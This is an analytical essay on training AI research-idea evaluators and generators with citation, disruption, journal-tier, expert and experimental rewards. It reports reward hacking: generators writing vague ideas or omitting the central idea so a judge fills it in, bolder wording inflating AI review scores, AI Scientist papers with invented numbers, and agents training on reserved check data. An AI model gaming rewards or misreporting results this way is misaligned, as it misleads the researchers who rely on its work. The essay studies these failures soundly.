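Disruption is also different from novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan measured novelty from a paper's own references, whereas disruption depends on what later authors cite. Leibel and Bornmann describe two studies that compared them. In one, which looked at highly cited classics, papers with new methods had higher disruption scores, but papers with new theories or new results had lower ones. In the other, a survey of life scientists in Japan, a related measure rose with how original the scientists considered their theories, but not with how original they considered their methods. An evaluator trained on disruption could therefore learn to give lower scores to some kinds of novel work.

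This distinction matters for prediction because an evaluator of new ideas has only the text. The entity-based index, which uses the subject headings that specialists assign to biomedical papers, shows how much an evaluator might learn from it. The first part of the index measures whether a paper contains headings, or combinations of headings, that its references lack, which anyone can check on the day of publication. The second part measures whether later papers use the new headings or keep using the old ones.

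In tests that Leibel and Bornmann summarize, the best version of this index gave higher scores to papers that F1000Prime experts or the magazine *Science* had singled out as breakthroughs than to other papers with similar citation counts. The original disruption index gave the breakthroughs lower scores in both tests. But even the entity-based index explained very little of the difference between breakthroughs and other papers, and it failed to identify prize-winning papers. Its designers found that the part based on later papers contributed more than the part based on the paper itself, which is the only part available in advance.

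An evaluator given only an abstract has even less information, because it lacks the reference list. It would have to infer which famous work the paper cites and predict whether later authors will stop citing that work. It could match many labels more easily by recognizing kinds of paper that score highly for other reasons, such as statistical reports or papers on topics without a famous predecessor. High pairwise accuracy would not rule out this shortcut, so a developer would need to test the evaluator on pairs of research articles that cite the same famous work.

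### Using disruption as a label

The disruption index measures something different from citation counts, so it could add information as a label, and it would work best combined with them. Leibel and Bornmann describe a proposal to rate papers on both citations and disruption, and to call a paper revolutionary only if it is high on both. This would exclude papers that score high on disruption because hardly anyone read them. Using both scales would also let a developer still give credit to influential work that consolidates a field, like Ketterle's.

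The developer would first have to limit the data to research articles with complete reference lists, at least ten references and at least ten citations. The available evidence favors DI5 over the original formula, although its lead on the F1000Prime tags was small. The developer would also have to wait, because Lin and colleagues say that scores can take ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive papers, which tend to gain recognition late. They found that small teams appear less disruptive than large ones after five years but more disruptive over longer periods. In December 2026, the newest papers with a ten-year record are from 2016.

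Even carefully made labels would be most reliable for extreme cases. In the F1000Prime sample, the original index had a median of -0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.013, so the order of two typical papers often depends on a handful of citations. The experts' milestones and nominations show that the index can help separate landmark papers from ordinary ones, but not that it can rank two reasonable ideas on the same subject, as research judgment usually requires.

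### Using disruption as a reward

The index is much less suitable as a reward. A system that writes complete papers and is rewarded for their eventual disruption scores can raise those scores by citing fewer sources, citing sources that databases don't cover, or leaving out the work it depends on most. All of these make the paper less honest and less useful to readers. These are cases of the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a short list of obscure references can accompany a new research direction but doesn't create one.

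The idea generators that Tong and colleagues and Kale and colleagues trained don't write reference lists, so they could not use this method directly, and their reward would depend on an evaluator's estimate of disruption. A generator could raise that estimate by calling its proposal a break with the past and not mentioning the existing methods it resembles. It would also earn little reward for proposing replications or careful tests of existing theories, because researchers tend to cite such work together with what it tests.

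Group-relative training would make small differences between scores more harmful. Suppose four ideas have predicted scores of -0.002, -0.001, -0.001 and 0. Their advantages are the same as for scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, so the generator would learn as strongly from a difference of 0.002 as from a difference of 2, even though the smaller one could easily be an error in the evaluator's prediction. A developer could set a minimum gap below which ideas count as tied, but most papers score close to zero, so most groups of ideas would then give the generator nothing to learn from.

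## What happens when research is optimized against the score

Rewarding tiny or accidental differences in a score is dangerous with any evaluator, not just the disruption index. Even an evaluator that does well on published papers can be unsafe as a reward, because training can push an idea generator towards proposals unlike those papers.

Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one kind of proposal, and 1 in 1,000 published papers is of that kind. Only about 0.2% of test pairs would include such a paper, so the flaw could lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose a generator writes these proposals at the same rate, and the evaluator picks the proposal it rates highest from a batch. A batch of 8 has a 0.8% chance of containing an overrated proposal, but a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and the evaluator will probably pick it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse,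 because each time such a proposal wins, the generator becomes more likely to write another.

### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization is hard to observe in research because nobody knows the true value of an idea. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI avoided this problem by treating the scores of one large "gold" reward model as correct. They used that model to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

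The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the team optimized by picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

d × (α - β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, α is the initial benefit and β reflects the damage from the smaller model's errors. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25, at a distance of 2.5.

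Choosing the best answer from a batch increases this distance slowly. *MIRAI* selected from 32 proposals, and taking the best of 32 corresponds to a d of about 1.6. Taking the best of 1,000 corresponds to about 2.4. Reinforcement learning can go much further, which is one reason to treat using the score as a filter differently from using it as a reward.

Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved random errors cannot explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising, but more slowly than expected. In their experiments, a penalty for moving far from the starting model did not help much. It worked like stopping the training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the settings. Stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop, and a developer who rewards predicted citations has no gold score to monitor.

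Another remedy is to collect fresh feedback on the model's new output and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Fresh feedback on a chatbot's answers takes days to collect, but for a generated idea, somebody would have to do the research and then wait years for citations.

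More labels also bring limited gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. A tenfold increase in Tong and colleagues' 720,341 pairs would raise it by about 8%.

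Even this is optimistic for citations, because the labels in these experiments had only random errors, while citation labels are also systematically biased.

Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. This reward still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The harm from an imperfect reward depends on whether its errors favour the outputs that optimization can reach.

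*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a score rose without a matching gain in quality. The experiment rewarded a legal-reasoning model for surface features such as legal citations and jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the score for these features climbed from -0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward, for correctness, stayed close to zero. The team designed the reward to be superficial, so the result shows how far the two can diverge but doesn't indicate how often this happens.

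In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator to answer research questions taken from accepted machine learning papers. A language model judge gave a reward of 1 if the proposed idea matched the paper's abstract and 0 otherwise. The generator learned to earn the reward by writing very long or very vague ideas. It also learned to leave out the central idea, which the judge then filled in itself and rewarded.

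On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 15% of the ideas that a single judge approved did not deserve approval. A panel of judges that debated each idea made no such mistakes. But Salimi and colleagues had used the same examples to choose among judge designs, so the panel may still approve undeserving ideas if a generator finds new tricks.

### Wording that raises a score

The easiest way to raise a score is to describe the same research differently. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined the abstracts of 99,277 articles submitted to the REF and compared ChatGPT's quality scores with reading difficulty, calculated from sentence and word length. Abstracts that were harder to read had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of 34 subjects, but higher expert scores in only 9. In engineering, the correlation between reading difficulty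 and score was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts.

The expert figures were averages for whole departments, which weakens their correlation with any feature of a single abstract. However, the gap also appeared in a smaller set of health and life science articles that Thelwall had scored individually.

Citations generally had a weaker correlation with reading difficulty, and it was usually negative, so training on citations might reduce a language model's bias toward complicated prose. However, Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of 4.3 million papers in which papers with more complex abstracts tended to be cited more.

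Abstracts that claim novelty also tend to get higher scores from ChatGPT. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched 98,820 abstracts for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach". The 17.5% of abstracts with at least one such phrase scored between 0.080 and 0.106 points higher on the REF's four-point scale, depending on the broad subject area. In health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 points for originality and almost zero for rigour.

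Neither study shows that the wording caused the higher scores. Researchers who do original work have good reason to call it original, and technical subjects may need long words. Showing manipulation would require changing the wording while keeping the research the same.

Kousha and Thelwall summarize several experiments that optimized research against a score. In one, language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally scored the bolder versions higher and the cautious versions lower, although the effect varied between models. In another, researchers repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using AI review scores as feedback. Ratings from three models rose even though the rest of each paper stayed the same.

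These experiments show that wording can raise a score, at least when language models review machine learning papers. The second is also close to training an idea generator by reinforcement learning. Neither experiment tested an evaluator trained on citations, which might respond to different phrases or be harder to sway. A developer could test such an evaluator by giving it two descriptions of the same idea and measuring how often the bolder one scores higher.

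### Checking generated ideas against later papers

If wording can sway language-model judges, their approval is weak evidence that a generator has improved. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) tried to replace these judges with a comparison to later research. The test gives a generator only papers published before June 2023, then compares its ideas with 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months.

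A program measures how similar each idea is to each paper, much as Tong and colleagues did to match papers by topic, and counts a similarity of at least 0.96 as a match. Each matching paper has an impact score of

0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the papers, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

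Jiang tested 100 ideas from a language model that retrieved earlier papers before writing and 100 from the same model without retrieval. A different model, Qwen3-32B, also rated all 200 ideas on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Average *HINDSIGHT* score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
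| Judge's rating for novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's rating for expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's rating for feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

Ideas written with retrieval scored 2.5 times as high on *HINDSIGHT* as ideas written without it, but the judge's overall ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.584). Among the ideas written with retrieval, *HINDSIGHT* scores correlated negatively with judged novelty (-0.29) and positively with judged feasibility (0.25). Neither correlation was statistically significant among the ideas written without retrieval.

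Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, the judge gave 8.0 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched no paper, and 7.33 to a more specific proposal about image generation that matched a paper with 53 citations. This is a good reason to be cautious about training a generator to maximize such a judge's scores.

However, the correlation could be negative even if the judge recognized novelty perfectly. An original idea is by definition unlike what other people are working on, so it is less likely to match their papers.

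Most of the 2.5-fold difference comes from how often ideas matched anything. Among those that did, the average scores were about 0.37 and 0.28, a ratio of only 1.3. Retrieval may also make an idea read more like a published paper, which would raise its similarity score without making it a better forecast.

Citations probably contributed little to the typical score. The median for ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, just above the 0.4 that a match gets for appearing at a leading conference. Because a few papers have very high citation counts, the rescaled count for an ordinary paper is close to zero. *HINDSIGHT* therefore depends on the same publication record as the citation-trained evaluators, and in practice it relies mostly on venue prestige.

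The language model that wrote the ideas had also seen text up to December 2023, six months into the period whose research the ideas were meant to anticipate. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but the overlap means the model could have already seen some of that research. One of the best matches was to IP-Adapter, an image-generation method from August 2023. Both systems used the same model, so the overlap matters less for the comparison between them than for the claim that either one anticipated new research.

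An idea that nobody else pursued scores zero, whether it was foolish or ahead of its time. Jiang acknowledges this conformity bias and considers it acceptable in a test. It would matter more if developers followed the suggestion to optimize against the score. A generator would then score highest by proposing ideas that several groups were about to publish anyway, which is when its advice is least useful.

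### Crowding into popular topics

Critics of automated science expect it to crowd researchers into popular topics. This can happen when an evaluator scores ideas without accounting for how many other people will get the same advice. Suppose a good answer to one question would gain 40 citations, a good answer to another would gain 30, and the evaluator recommends the first question to every laboratory that asks. If ten laboratories follow the advice and share the citations equally, each gets 4, and nobody answers the second question.

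The best evidence on crowding concerns the use of AI in science generally. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not, but the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper.

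Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, which probably explains much of the narrowing. A topic's popularity and funding had almost no relationship with it. The researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. AI papers share some vocabulary, which could make them seem more similar than their subjects are.

Most of these papers used AI to analyse data, and none of the measurements isolates the effect of an idea generator. But the study shows that a practice associated with more citations for individuals can also be associated with a narrower range of research overall. It is a reasonable conjecture that citation-trained generators would have the same effect, because the generator in Tong and colleagues' experiment could move to a more popular topic.

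An evaluator can also have its own topic biases. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, used two language models to score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients or students.

The difference could reflect the articles' quality. But the second model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, systematically favoured other topics, including machine learning, so at least one of the two models must be biased. If every laboratory used the same model, its preferences would push them all towards the same topics.

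### Less variety among ideas

A generator can also lose variety within a single topic, because reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the highest-scoring kind of idea. In an idealized version of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Aouad and colleagues also used in their experiments, the new share of each kind of idea is proportional to

old share × e^(b × score)

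where b is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table starts with three equally common kinds of idea.

| Kind of idea | Score | Share before training | Share if b = 5 | Share if b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 33% | 67% | 98% |
| B | 0.8 | 33% | 24% | 2% |
| C | 0.6 | 33% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

With the weaker penalty, kinds B and C almost disappear, even though a modest error in the evaluator could explain their lower scores. Comparing ideas in a tournament doesn't prevent this. The average reward is always 0.5, so eight versions of one idea get the same total reward as eight different ideas.

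Variety is valuable because most research ideas fail. If each of ten unrelated ideas has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. If all ten are versions of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%.

For citation-trained generators, this loss of variety is a mathematical prediction. Tong and colleagues leave recognizing distinctive and diverse ideas to future work. A developer could measure the loss with little effort by asking the generator for a hundred ideas from the same paper before and after training, then having people count the distinct ideas in each set without knowing which is which.

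### Replications and negative results

A generator rewarded for predicted citations will rarely propose replications after enough training. The replications that Ankel-Peters and Fiala tracked received few citations, so an accurate evaluator should rank a replication below most other follow-ups. If a replication is one of eight ideas in a tournament and loses every comparison, its advantage is about -1.5, however useful the study would be.

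A generator would also get no credit for steering researchers away from unpublished dead ends. *HINDSIGHT*, for example, gives an idea zero whether someone tried it and abandoned it without publishing or nobody tried it.

This distortion is still a conjecture, because nobody appears to have counted how often a generator proposes replications before and after citation training. Crowding could even counteract it, since Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work by many scientists on the same questions may help with replication. A developer could also avoid the problem by reserving a fixed share of proposals for replications and comparing those only with one another.

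### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

So far the evaluator has stayed the same while the generator changed, but in practice reviewers also respond to what authors send them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that AI authors and AI reviewers both have weaknesses. In an independent test of Sakana's AI Scientist, which automates research from idea to paper, five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In a separate study, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that other AI systems had deliberately fabricated.

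These results were observed, though in small or adversarial tests. Liu and colleagues then use a mathematical game to model how such weaknesses could reinforce one another. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to win acceptance. Reviewers choose between careful checking and proxy review, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. Humans or AI systems can play either role, and each group gradually shifts towards the choice that brings greater rewards.

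Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that rely on proxies. With the team's example numbers, the two payoffs are

- author's gain from aiming for acceptance = -0.1 + 0.4 × y
- reviewer's gain from proxy review = -0.2 + 0.4 × x

Authors start to favour work aimed at acceptance once more than 25% of reviews rely on proxies. Reviewers start to favour proxies once more than 50% of authors aim for acceptance, because such work takes little effort to produce and adds to reviewers' workload. The game has two stable outcomes: either all authors explore and all reviewers review carefully, or all authors aim for acceptance and all reviewers rely on proxies. The starting shares and the speed at which each side adapts determine which outcome follows.

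Reviewers accept 65% of submissions in both outcomes, so publication counts look the same, but the scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the first and 0.39 in the second. Partial measures may not reverse the decline. To guarantee a recovery through audits alone, an institution would need careful, separately funded checks of more than 75% of submissions.

Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers as illustrations. The drop from 0.65 to 0.39 follows from their assumption that an accepted paper is worth 0.6 if its author aimed for acceptance and 1 if its author explored. When they set the first value to 1.2 instead, the proxy outcome became the better one, at 0.78. The game also has two stable outcomes only if each group's behaviour strengthens the other's incentive. When the team removed the effect of authors on reviewers, both starting points they tried led to careful review. The game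 shows that a lasting decline is possible, but the evidence does not yet show that science is in one.

### People chase citations too

Automation changes how fast research is optimized against a metric, how much work this produces and how many people depend on one evaluator. Defenders of citation training can reply that human science already has all the problems described above. Researchers choose fashionable topics, promote their own papers and avoid replications because their careers depend on publications and citations, so a trained generator may only do openly what they already do. This is a good answer to anyone who compares automated science with an ideal version of human science, but it doesn't address the differences in speed and scale.

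A researcher waits years to learn how a paper was received, and can act on such feedback perhaps a few dozen times in a career. Tong and colleagues trained their generator on 4,000 papers with eight ideas for each, so one pass through the data produces 32,000 scored ideas. A generator can therefore learn to exploit a weakness in the evaluator long before there is any citation data that could reveal it.

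Scale matters because people's capacity to check claims does not grow with the number of claims. You and colleagues calculate how closely a venue's scores follow the truth when reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by proxies. The correlation is

1 / √(1 + (1 - q)² × r)

where r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance in the papers' true value. Suppose r is 4 and reviewers can check 60% of papers, which gives a correlation of 0.78. If the number of papers triples and checking capacity stays the same, reviewers can check only 20%, and the correlation falls to 0.53. Nobody has to behave worse for this to happen.

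Human judges also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If ten judges have equally large errors, the variance of their average error, compared with one judge's, is

s + (1 - s) / 10

where s is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors the variance falls to 10% of one judge's. With a correlation of 0.6 it falls only to 64%, and ten laboratories that all consult the same evaluator get no reduction at all. Human judges share some prejudices too, such as a respect for famous journals, so their errors are not independent either. The advantage of many judges is real but easy to overstate.

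One advantage of a single evaluator is that its developer can correct a bias for every user at once, which nobody can do for thousands of hiring committees. But to find the bias, the developer needs evidence of merit that does not come from the evaluator or the citation record.

### Whether anyone has carried out the ideas

The most direct evidence would come from carrying out the research that a citation-trained generator proposes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial, although Tong and colleagues suggest that future work could implement some of their generator's ideas.

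A useful trial would pair ideas from a citation-trained generator with ideas from the same model before that training, give both the same budget, and ask experts to compare the results without knowing which was which. If the experts judged the trained generator's result better in 60% of pairs, the trial would need about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Completing the roughly 380 projects would be very expensive in most laboratory sciences, but may be affordable in areas of computing where AI agents can run the experiments.

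## Whether other training targets do better

Carrying out hundreds of generated ideas is too expensive to do routinely for training data, so developers who distrust citations need a cheaper substitute. Researchers have tried the tier of the journal that accepted a paper, several outcomes combined, expert preferences, and experimental results. The table compares these with citations.

| Target | What it measures | Labels in one study | Delay | An easy way to game it |
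|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Use by later authors | 720,341 pairs | Years | Move to a popular topic |
| Journal tier | Which journal accepted the work | 2,094 to 5,593 papers per field | Until publication | Imitate the framing of leading journals |
| Several outcomes | Citations, prizes, patents, news and software use | 215,928 pairs | Months to decades | Promise something newsworthy |
| Expert preferences | Opinions of a proposal before anyone tries it | 92 pairs | Hours | Write to the panel's tastes |
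| Experimental results | Performance on a set task | 8 tasks | Hours or days | Cheat on the score, or pick an easy task |

### Editorial decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue that journal tier is a better training target than citations. Journal tier records editors' and reviewers' decisions about whether work deserves attention. Citations come years later, after the journal's prestige and the authors' networks have influenced who reads the paper. Individual reviewers are unreliable. The team cites an analysis of 48 studies that put agreement between reviewers at 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But thousands of their decisions over decades produce a fairly stable hierarchy of journals. Gong and colleagues argue that a model can learn the shared standard behind that hierarchy, even though no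 single reviewer could write it down.

The team tested this in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, and a language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results and the names of the authors and journal. The team trained small models to predict the tier from the pitch, then tested them on articles published after June 2025. Each test set had equal numbers from the four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

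The best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Two general-purpose models without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, averaged 34% and 31%. In the tenth of cases where the trained models' confidence was highest, they were right 94.6% of the time on average.

In management, the team also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority vote matched the journal's tier for 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote had a clear winner, while the best trained model matched it for 59.2% of all 120 pitches.

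This doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than editors do, because the right answer was the journal's tier. Training on 4,479 examples had taught the model where the lines between tiers fall, whereas the editors worked from a written description. Suppose an editor ranks four pitches perfectly, one from each tier, but is one tier stricter than the answer key. The editor calls them strong, fair, limited and limited when the key has exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Only one of the four matches, which is no better than guessing. Something like this probably happened, because the editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, but they agreed moderately well on the order. They also spent a median of about 15 minutes on eight pitches, far less than a real review takes.

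Comparing pitches in pairs avoids having to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. On 300 pairs of management pitches, a trained GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher tier 84.3% of the time, against 76.0% for the same model before training and 77.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. General-purpose models could therefore already rank most pairs correctly, and training added about eight points. Group-relative training uses only comparisons within a group of ideas, so this gain matters more for a reward model than the much larger gains on the four-tier test.

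The label also has weaknesses. It applies to the whole journal, so every article in a top journal counts as exceptional. A good idea may end up in a lower tier because its authors carried it out badly or because they never submitted it to a better journal, and the published record doesn't show which. The label also isn't independent of citations, because in seven of the eight fields the team checked the experts' tiers against evidence that included journal impact factors. In management, team members with expertise in the field assigned the tiers themselves.

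A model could also predict the tier from the topic alone, without judging the idea. In economics, the lowest tier includes *Agricultural Economics*, the *Journal of Cultural Economics* and *Post-Soviet Affairs*, while the top tier consists of five general journals, so a model could learn to place papers on farming or museums at the bottom. The economics results are consistent with this. The best single model identified 80% of the lowest-tier pitches but only 46% of the top-tier ones, and it often confused the two highest tiers, where the journals differ less in subject matter. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would not be near chance if surface cues were enough, but an untrained model has not been trained on which topics go with which tier on the team's lists. Comparing pitches on the same topic from different tiers would be a better test.

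The wording of the pitches also matters. When the team replaced the full pitches with statements of 40 to 60 words, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model evidently relied on the framing around an idea, and an idea generator can easily learn to produce that framing.

Using journal tier as the target avoids the long wait for citations and the influence of publicity after publication, but not the influence of prestige, because a tier is a measure of a journal's prestige. Gong and colleagues propose using their models to sort submissions rather than to replace reviewers, and warn that the models may reproduce journals' preference for incremental work.

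### Several outcomes at once

Another approach is to combine several flawed measures. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, assembled 215,928 pairs across 19 fields and seven outcomes. For most outcomes, one item in each pair had at least twice the other's count. For awards, one paper had won a prize and the other had not. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after training on all seven outcomes together.

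| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| Awards | 68.0% | 83.7% |
| References in patents | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| News and social media | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Dataset downloads | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| AI model downloads | 54.1% | 64.4% |

Models trained on a single outcome averaged 63.2%, compared with 68.5% for the model trained on all the outcomes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the outcomes provide complementary information. That may be right, but the combined model also had several times as many training pairs, which could explain some of its lead. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same number of pairs.

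Awards were the easiest outcome to predict. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a small committee's preferences are more consistent than those of thousands of readers. Fame probably helped too, since models have usually been trained on a lot of text about Nobel-winning work before the test. Trained models averaged 89.8% on Nobel Prize papers but 74.8% on best-paper awards. The team acknowledges that some of its pairs test recognition instead of forecasting.

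*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that help by giving models only evidence from before a cutoff, usually January 2025, and no internet access. The models answered more than 30,000 questions about later citations, conference awards, researchers' next topics and benchmark results. For the awards, they had to place 2025 papers in one of four tiers, from a secondary conference track to best paper. The best score in the main comparison was 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models are now old, and choosing among tiers is harder than choosing between two papers, so the contrast with 83.7% overstates the effect of memory. It still suggests that awards are harder to predict than Zhu and colleagues' results imply.

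The frozen evidence makes *Proof of Time* a cleaner test but doesn't make its outcomes better training targets. Its citation labels date from late 2025, less than a year after the papers appeared. The questions about researchers' next topics reward a model for predicting what researchers will work on, which may differ from what they should work on. Ye and colleagues call all these signals imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea.

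Combining outcomes doesn't remove the biases they share, since a famous laboratory can attract citations, news coverage and downloads. Zhu and colleagues also warn that Goodhart's law would apply if funders or employers relied on such predictions. They want their models to help people find and filter papers, not to evaluate science on their own.

### Expert preferences

All the targets so far describe finished work. Research judgment requires comparing ideas before anyone has tried them, which experts can do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to do this. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

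At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading the proposal (17%). More often, the researchers had different expectations about what would work (23%), or gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty (21%). Better instructions could prevent the mistakes but not the differences in values.

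Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals, using confident, revised judgments in which one researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the labels. For some pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they had to simulate the comparison. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

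The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and every other model was within the range of chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points. A commenter on the *TASTE* discussion page objected to the comparison with people because the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. A reply confirmed this and said that human agreement had beaten chance only after the revisions.

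These results look far worse than those for citations, where GPT-5.4 picked the more cited paper in 81.6% of pairs without any special training. One possible reason is that expert labels are less certain than citation counts. Suppose two researchers each identify the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

a² + (1 - a)²

Agreement of 77% implies that about 87% of the labels are correct, so a perfect judge would match 87% of them. A model that matches 60% would pick the better proposal roughly 64% of the time. Uncertain labels therefore explain only a few points of the gap.

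As with *TastyBench*, the choice of items probably explains more. The *TASTE* proposals had no results, and all came from one model, after several rounds of automated selection had removed the weaker ones. Models also favoured proposals that answered the research question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

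The low scores could therefore mean that models lack judgment about ideas, or that ranking similar proposals is hard for anyone. Baig and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, so the scores don't show that citation training fails on such proposals. Testing an evaluator on the same 92 pairs before and after citation training would take little compute and help show whether the training improves its rankings.

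The main obstacle to training on expert preferences is the amount of expert time it takes. *TASTE* scheduled two and a half hours for each researcher to score and discuss the proposals for five questions. For 45 questions and four researchers, that comes to about 90 hours, or roughly one hour for every pair in the benchmark. A looser filter would yield many more pairs from the same work, but their labels would be less reliable. At one hour per pair, one person would need about 400 working years to match Tong and colleagues' 720,341 citation pairs.

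A small panel's labels also reflect its members' own tastes. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A generator trained on such labels could learn to match the tastes of ten people without producing better ideas. Experts can also be wrong about untested ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work in which expert reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

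### Results of experiments

Experimental results settle some questions that readers and experts cannot. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to plan the next one. Because the coding agent is always the same, differences in the models' programming skill have little effect on the comparison.

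The score measures how efficiently a model uses computing time. If the best human expert on a task needs 40 hours on a graphics chip to reach a certain result, and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks.

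Such a score has clear advantages over citations as a training signal. It arrives within days, and an author's fame or a topic's popularity can't change it. It also counts failed experiments, which the publication record mostly omits. A generator can still cheat, but the cheating is easier to catch. The models in *TasteVal* never saw the final test data, and an automated auditor searched every run for rule-breaking. People then confirmed the cases it found. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the four newest models that Jaffe and Sherburn list. That is encouraging, but the tasks were used only for testing, and training on these scores would create more pressure to find loopholes.

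Predicting results takes even fewer resources, because one record of past experiments can train and test many models. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from their runs and asked models to predict each score from the description and the earlier results. They measured the average error relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gave an error of 0.608, and random variation accounted for at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between these figures. This ability is directly useful because a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it.

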